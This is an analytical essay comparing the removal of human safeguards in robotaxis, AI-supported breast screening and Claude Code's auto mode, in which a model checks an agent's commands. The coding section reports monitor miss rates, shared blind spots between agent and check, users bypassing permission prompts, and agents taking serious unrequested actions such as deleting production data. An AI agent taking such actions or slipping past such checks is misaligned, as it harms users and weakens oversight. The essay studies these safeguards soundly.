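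Tesla then launched the Cybercab, a taxi it designed to run without a driver. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four happened during driverless taxi work, at about 5 miles an hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in trials with a test driver aboard. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles the Cybercabs drove.

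### What remains when the driver leaves

Remote staff take over part of the safety driver's work. The California DMV distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. An assistant might tell a stopped car which side of an obstruction to pass, but the software still drives the car.

A remote assistant usually depends on the car to request help, much as the pilot asleep during cruise depends on a colleague to wake them. Nothing prompted the Cruise car to request help, because its software had already selected pulling over. Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. So many cars requested confirmation before crossing that responses slowed, and some cars blocked the streets.

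If a driverless car can't continue, its fallback is usually to stop somewhere stable. This protects passengers from many faults, and it is a big advantage over an airliner, which can't stop in mid-air. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and this fallback doesn't help when the car fails to recognise the danger.

Companies also limit where and when their cars drive, and the cars must be unable to drive themselves outside those limits. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for public service, requires a company to name the areas, types of road and weather its cars can handle. The company must also monitor each driverless car continuously over a backup communications network. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Remote staff must answer emergency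 calls within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise a car.

A new California law, SB 1246, adds fines of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency crews for more than 30 minutes and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). These measures mostly limit harm after something has gone wrong.

### California's stages

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. They require a company to test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to offer a public service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

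| Step | Cars and other light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| From testing with a driver to testing without one | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| From driverless testing to public service | Another 50,000 miles | Another 500,000 miles |
| Adding a type of road, an area or more than 15 mph to a service's top speed | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

These distances are far too short to establish how often the cars injure people. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, the 95% upper confidence limit on its injury rate is still nearly 80 times the human rate. The mileage is better understood as a minimum amount of practice, and the argument for safety has to rest on other evidence.

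The DMV looks for that argument in a safety case, which the company must describe in its application. The safety case must cover hardware and software faults, bad decisions by a system that is working as designed, the car's artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it. The agency can approve public service only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rules don't define this phrase. A taxi company also needs separate permission from the state's utilities commission.

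The most useful evidence comes from the first stage, while the driver is still in the car. Each month, companies must report every time a test driver took over because of a system failure, giving the time, place and cause in plain language. They can't omit a takeover because a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened without it. This is close to parallel running, since the reports show how often the safeguard is used before anyone removes it. However, the rules define a failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, so a company might argue that a poor choice by software that hasn't malfunctioned doesn't qualify.

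A permit covers only the conditions the company has named, so a taxi service approved for city streets needs an amended permit before it can use freeways. The amendment requires 25,000 miles of testing, which can be done with or without a driver. If a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 5,000 miles, it would meet about five during that testing. Even if it handled all five correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

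### Closed lanes on Highway 101

Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes throughout 2026. In June the company recalled 3,871 taxis, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Such recalls are usually software updates.

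From 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had made the company halt freeway rides in California.

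The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's 82% figure. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Spread over 270 million miles, that would be about one every 25 million miles, and none of them would appear in a count of injury crashes. But the danger to road workers depends on how often cars enter a closure when they reach one. Eleven entries would be one in 1,000 if Waymo's cars had met 11,000 closures, but one in ten if they had met 110. The crash average would be nearly the same in either case, because closures make up so little of the driving.

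The DMV could act without waiting for an injury, because its rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating while officials investigate. When it finds such a hazard, it can immediately restrict the fleet's size, hours, area or types of road, or require a test driver in the car. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to the permits for public service and driverless testing. Waymo can apparently still test on freeways with a driver in the seat, so the DMV has brought back the safety driver only on freeways, where the evidence that the cars were safe without one had not held up.

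On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which can happen on any city street. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that Waymo had already sent an update for the hand signals but had no final fix for the closed lanes.

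In California, an unresolved recall of the driving software is enough to justify immediate suspension, so the DMV could have taken Waymo's whole fleet off the road. Instead, it restricted only freeway driving. To regain freeway access, Waymo must submit data showing that it has corrected the problem, but the rules don't specify how many closures its cars must handle correctly first.

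## Breast screening: replacing the second radiologist with AI

Medical researchers can randomly assign people to a service with or without a safeguard, so they don't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, as Waymo's researchers did for human drivers' crashes on the same streets. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the AI-supported service, an AI system selected the scans that needed both radiologists, and one radiologist read the rest. This service found more cancers with little more than half the reading work. The evidence is strong, but it comes from one product in one part of Sweden, and a radiologist still read every scan.

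### Two readers for each scan

In Britain, fewer than one screening mammogram in a hundred shows signs of cancer, according to the Xinhua news report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026). A radiologist who has looked at dozens of normal images can easily overlook a faint tumour in the next one. European guidelines therefore recommend that two readers examine each scan, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes.

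In the British procedure, as O'Hare describes it for Imperial College London, two readers examine each scan separately and each decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader makes the final decision, a step called arbitration. The second reader sometimes knows what the first decided, which makes the check less independent.

The main pressure to drop the second reader comes from a staff shortage. Britain has 29% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and O'Hare reports a forecast that the shortfall will reach 39% by 2029. Radiologists who spend less time on normal scans could spend more on biopsies and diagnosis.

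### What the MASAI trial changed

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, the procedure was as follows:

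1. An AI system called Transpara gave the scan a score from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning the highest risk of cancer.
2. One radiologist read the scan if it scored 1 to 9, and two read it if it scored 10.
3. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that reading work fell by 44.3% in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women. That would reduce two readings per scan to an average of about 1.1, so roughly nine scans in ten must have had only one reader.

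Under the Swedish rule, a scan kept its second reader only if the AI gave it the top score for cancer risk. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, tested the same version of the AI, Transpara, on past scans. Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared later. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the scans from that second group would have had a single reader.

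| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures in the first row come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, at about 1.5% of women without cancer.

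The control group's result also shows how much two radiologists' mistakes overlap. In a reader study cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, radiologists working without AI caught 83% of cancers. If two such readers made independent mistakes, together they would miss about 3%, but the Swedish pairs missed 26%. Test scans differ from routine ones, and some of the missed tumours were probably still too small to see. But many must have been hard for anyone to spot, and a second reader adds little protection against those.

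### A margin chosen in advance

The trial's main purpose was to check that the AI-supported service did not miss more cancers. Because no trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, researchers choose in advance the largest increase in harm they would accept, called the margin, and test whether the results rule out anything worse. If so, they call the new arrangement non-inferior.

Gommers and colleagues measured harm by the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They set a margin of 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's had to be below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

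The AI-supported service therefore narrowly passed. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

Choosing the margin is partly an ethical decision about how much extra risk is acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 350 more interval cancers for every million women screened. A margin is useful because it turns "an equivalent level of safety", the test EASA applied to removing the second pilot, into a number that a trial can pass or fail.

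It also prevents researchers from treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety. A trial a tenth of the size with the same ratio would have had a confidence interval of about 0.34 to 2.3. The difference would still not have been significant, but researchers could not have ruled out a doubling of interval cancers.

### Why interval cancers matter

Testing the AI by how often it agrees with the radiologist it might replace would be cheaper, but it would reward the AI for repeating the radiologist's mistakes. A tumour that both missed would count as agreement, and one that only the AI found would look like a false alarm. Counting only the cancers found at screening has a similar flaw, because it leaves out tumours that every reader missed.

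Interval cancers are found independently of the readers' decisions, for example when a woman notices a lump, so they reveal screening errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Some of these tumours were not visible at the time of the scan, but random assignment should spread them about evenly between the groups.

Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Radiologists might have found many of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped those women. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them still raised sensitivity but led to treatment the women did not need.

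Some evidence suggests that much of the extra detection was useful. An expert panel points out in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although the researchers did not test that difference statistically. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows whether the new arrangement saves lives.

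The researchers removed a reader and added an AI at the same time, which also complicates the result. The AI's marks on the images may have helped the remaining radiologist more than a second radiologist would have. If so, keeping both radiologists and adding the AI might find even more cancers. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tried this with two radiologists who could not see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the three readers did better than the usual two. MASAI is good evidence that a service can save a radiologist's time without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't show that the second radiologist had become useless.

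### Other products, updates and populations

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, an expert lists the trial's limitations. The researchers tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, the radiologists had moderate to high experience, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity.

Results elsewhere have been less impressive. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found almost no overall change in cancer detection compared with two human readers. MASAI was the only clear outlier among the studies that used AI to sort scans by risk. In studies that used AI as an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on how the service settled disagreements.

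A sensitivity setting chosen using old scans can work poorly on current ones, as British researchers found when they tried Google's AI at 12 London sites. On scans from 2015 and 2016, the AI had found more cancers than the first human reader. On current scans, it recalled more women than the study's target allowed, so the researchers made it less sensitive after two weeks, when it had read 3,678 scans, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. It still recalled more women than the human readers did. Because the deployment was observational, much like parallel running, the researchers could find the problem before the service depended on the AI.

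Software updates raise the same difficulty here as in nuclear protection systems. The MASAI researchers used version 1.7 of Transpara and published the interval cancer results more than three years after the last woman joined. In the Norwegian study, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women have a second reader. Repeating the trial for every version would take longer than each version is likely to stay in use.

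A radiologist is unlikely to notice if an update makes the AI worse. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year, of which about 40 come from women with cancer. If the AI begins to miss an extra 5% of cancers, that is two women a year, and their diagnoses may come many months later at another clinic. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently and found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

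MASAI also provides no direct evidence about AI reading scans without a radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, as AuntMinnie reported in 2023, but suspicious scans still went to a human consensus meeting. Autonomous AI has gone further in screening for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people in which a system working without a specialist caught 87.2% of cases and met the targets agreed with the US regulator. Evidence from a service that keeps one reader can't justify removing that reader, because no specialist would then be there to catch the AI's errors.

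### The British trial and other national decisions

On 23 November 2026, researchers in Cambridgeshire began recruiting for EDITH, which they describe as the largest trial of its kind. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its cost as £10 million and its length as three years. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day follows one of three procedures, chosen at random:

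- Two human experts read each scan, as now.
- One expert reads the scan first, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- The AI sorts the scans first. One expert reads those it considers low risk, and two read the others.

EDITH addresses several gaps left by MASAI. The researchers will randomly assign one of several AI products to each centre, compare the products on the same scans near the end of the trial, and analyse results by ethnicity and breast density. They also plan to develop a method for monitoring the software after a national rollout.

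To count as better, an AI procedure must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than two human readers, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. However, the first analysis will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers. That count needs three years of follow-up, so it can't be complete until late 2031 if recruitment ends in November 2028 as planned. A health service that acts on the first results would be relying on the weaker measure, although Gommers and colleagues' findings make that less risky.

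The National Health Service will change its breast screening programme only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to 张. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the programme, the researcher Clarisse de Vries notes in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. Radiologists have welcomed the EDITH trial but warn in the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't meet the immediate need for more staff.

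Ireland's health service is at an earlier stage, "exploring" AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers mainly take the images, so software that reads them would not directly relieve that shortage. The European panel was more positive and concluded that MASAI confirmed a future role for AI-supported reading in screening.

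### Readers who follow the AI

When only one radiologist remains, safety depends on that person catching the AI's mistakes. Several experiments suggest that people do this badly when they can see the AI's answer. Fatigue can cause a related problem for programmers who approve an AI agent's actions.

In the clearest experiment, whose results Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

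| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic. A real product would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's health depended on the answers in the experiment. But rare errors could be harder to catch, because readers would have more reason to trust the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a brain-scan study with only nine readers, false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not affect the most experienced.

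In screening, a missing warning may matter more than a wrong one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. At these rates, of every 100 cancers the AI misses, readers would also miss 61 with the prompts, instead of 29 without them. This raises β in the formula for harm per use, because the reader, who is the safeguard, becomes more likely to repeat the AI's errors. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

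MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's marks and may well have deferred to them, yet the AI-supported group had no more interval cancers than the margin allowed. That result already includes any harm from deference. But recruitment lasted only 20 months, and radiologists may come to trust the AI more after years of correct answers. Clinics whose readers are less experienced than those in the Swedish trial may also do worse.

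In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second radiologist who knows the first one's decision may therefore defer to it. A fair trial compares AI-supported screening with the double reading that clinics actually do, as MASAI did.

Training has not solved the problem. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial did not include untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

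Changing the order of reading might help more. In one of EDITH's AI procedures, the human expert looks for cancer before the AI does, and so can't copy its answer. In the other, the expert already knows the AI's risk rating, which could influence them even without any marks on the image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag a scan when a list contains more cancers than usual. They could shift the opposite way with a list of scans that the AI has rated low risk.

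### Loss of skill

Radiologists who rely on AI for years might also become worse at reading mammograms without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

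According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered.

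A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, and their rates before and after did not differ significantly.

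The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced doctors in their trial found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

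Early training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. The evidence is too limited to say that AI erodes skill in colonoscopy, let alone in mammography, which is a different task. Still, it gives screening programmes a reason to measure how well their radiologists read mammograms without AI before they come to depend on it.

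### Bringing back the second reader

Loss of skill matters most if a programme has to bring back the second radiologist. California could put test drivers back in Waymo's freeway cars by changing a permit, but a screening service that discovered a serious fault in its AI would need many more radiologists at once.

Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, which takes about 4.2 million readings with two readers each. A 44% cut would leave about 2.4 million. If the service then went back to two readers for everyone, the remaining staff would have to do 79% more reading, and hospitals could not quickly train replacements for radiologists who had retired or moved to other work. If the remaining radiologists had also lost some skill, two of them might catch fewer cancers than two did before the change. Fewer people would also be able to judge whether the AI was at fault.

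EDITH's design preserves some of this capacity. The AI can't read certain scans, such as those of women with cosmetic implants, so two human experts read them in every group. A programme could also keep two readers without AI for a random sample of ordinary scans. This would keep some radiologists in practice and let the programme continue comparing results with and without AI after each software update. Sánchez proposes auditing clinicians' unaided performance and tracking how often they disagree with the AI, but notes that researchers still need to test whether these measures give useful warning. A fall in disagreements could mean that the AI has improved or that readers have stopped checking it.

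## Coding agents: replacing human approval with an automated check

In Sweden's screening trial, a radiologist still read every scan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went further with Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each command before running it. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check of the agent's actions the default instead, after a test in which people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the check blocked 89%. The test is good evidence that the check does better than an inattentive user, but there is much weaker evidence on whether it does better than a careful one and on how often the agent and the check make the same mistake.

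### How users stopped reading the prompts

An approval prompt lets the user allow the agent's next command once, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. Reviewing the finished code can't replace this approval, because some actions leave no trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a command that deletes data and a file read that exposes secrets.

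Most approval prompts concern harmless commands, so they resemble an interlock's nuisance trips. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% that August. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

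A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a user should approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 are safe. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which suggests that they push back when they read a request. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

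Many users got rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed all permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had written similarly broad rules for Codex, the company's coding agent.

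Developers who carefully review their agents' code may still approve the agents' actions without a close look. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

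### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision changes with experience among Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Manual approval was still the default, so these users had chosen to turn it off. Some of the increase may come from people who distrusted the agent and stopped using it before their 750th session.

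Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concluded that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

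But an interruption is a weaker safeguard than a prompt, because it works only if somebody notices the problem in time, while a prompt holds the action back until somebody answers. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers said they stepped in when an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, about half as many as stepped in because it had misunderstood the task.

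Watching agents also becomes harder as they work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case a bad command appears, and some commands finish before anyone could read them.

### What the check does

Anthropic calls the new arrangement auto mode. Routine actions such as reading files run without the check. For riskier ones, a separate model compares the proposed action with what the user asked for and decides whether it may run. This model isn't given the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

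The check has two stages. In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, the fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage to review everything the first had flagged cut harmless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate to reduce false alarms.

The two-stage check can still be the safer choice if false alarms lead people to switch off a stricter one. If every user keeps the two-stage check on, 17% of dangerous actions get through. The stricter first stage alone would let through 6.6% for users who kept it on and 100% for users who turned it off, so the overall miss rate would reach 17% if just over 11% of users turned it off. This is a realistic worry because users already bypass the older prompts in a quarter of sessions.

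### The test with 1,053 people

For its main comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran the automated check on the same commands.

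People blocked 143 of the commands and the check blocked 937. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. This means that people and the check both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
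| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%) and missed 110. Removing the person would have raised the number missed to 116, while removing the check would have raised it to 910.

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught the usual 13.6%, or about 16 commands. So the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch. If the 1,053 cases were independent, chance would produce so large a gap less than one time in a hundred. But many testers may have seen the same commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used.

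The small overlap is a strong argument against making a person click through every prompt just to back up the check. The result is much less informative about a person who sees only a few important requests, because the testers handled many requests, most of them routine.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points, but the drop is what approval fatigue would produce. Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, though, because people missed 83% of the commands even near the beginning, far more than HSE's planning figure of about 10% for an industrial operator.

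### Inattentive and careful reviewers

The testers were not working on their own projects. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own company's database. But a regular user who has answered thousands of prompts over several months could be less attentive than someone who joined a study for a day. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

People can do much better when the task is different. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these improper actions. But they had only 18 decisions to make, they knew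 their job was to supervise, and a far larger share of the actions was improper than in ordinary use. Some of the improper actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

Yan tested a second arrangement in which a model allowed 8 routine actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 improper ones, to the user. People still approved 46% of the improper actions. A check that leaves the final decision to the user can therefore lose much of its benefit. The total of 943 blocked commands in Anthropic's study holds only if the user can't overrule the check.

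Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a fair baseline for choosing a default, because it describes what most people were doing. But it is a low baseline, since human approval had become a weaker safeguard, partly because Claude Code asked about so many harmless commands.

A reviewer who met HSE's planning figure would catch 90% of dangerous commands, about the same as the check's 89%. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would miss only about 1%, so it would be worth keeping both when a mistake could be very costly. Anthropic's advice is consistent with this. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. When it changed the default in August, it still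 recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. (A production system is one that real customers depend on.)

Some customers work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three companies that use auto mode, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns it off and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Both use their own judgement to decide when the default isn't good enough, but a less experienced user may not recognise a high-stakes change.

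### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined whether auto mode reduces actual harm. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic then counted sessions containing a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. These made up 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

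The result favours auto mode, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of 20,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions, or about one in 1,600, and in 24 auto mode sessions, or about one in 830. Auto mode would look better among flagged sessions but be worse overall. These session counts are invented, and the real ones could instead make auto mode look even better. Anthropic would need to publish the share of all sessions that were flagged in each mode to settle the matter.

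The users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have had different habits and given the agent different work. Anthropic could have assigned new users to a mode at random, as the Swedish researchers did with women invited for screening. A fair comparison would also count harm per task as well as per session, because in auto mode the agent does more before stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

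### Mistakes the agent and the check may share

Researchers supplied the 1,053 commands, so the test measures how often the check misses planted dangers. In the formula for harm per use, β describes how often the check misses the agent's own mistakes, which this test doesn't measure. If the agent and the check both learned to treat the same unsafe actions as safe, the agent will propose those actions and the check is likely to allow them.

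The check and the agent may make some of the same mistakes, because both are Claude models. In March the check ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could also serve as the agent in auto mode. The check has different instructions and sees different information, which should make its mistakes somewhat different from the agent's. The two are still more like two copies of one flight control computer than like Airbus's two different types.

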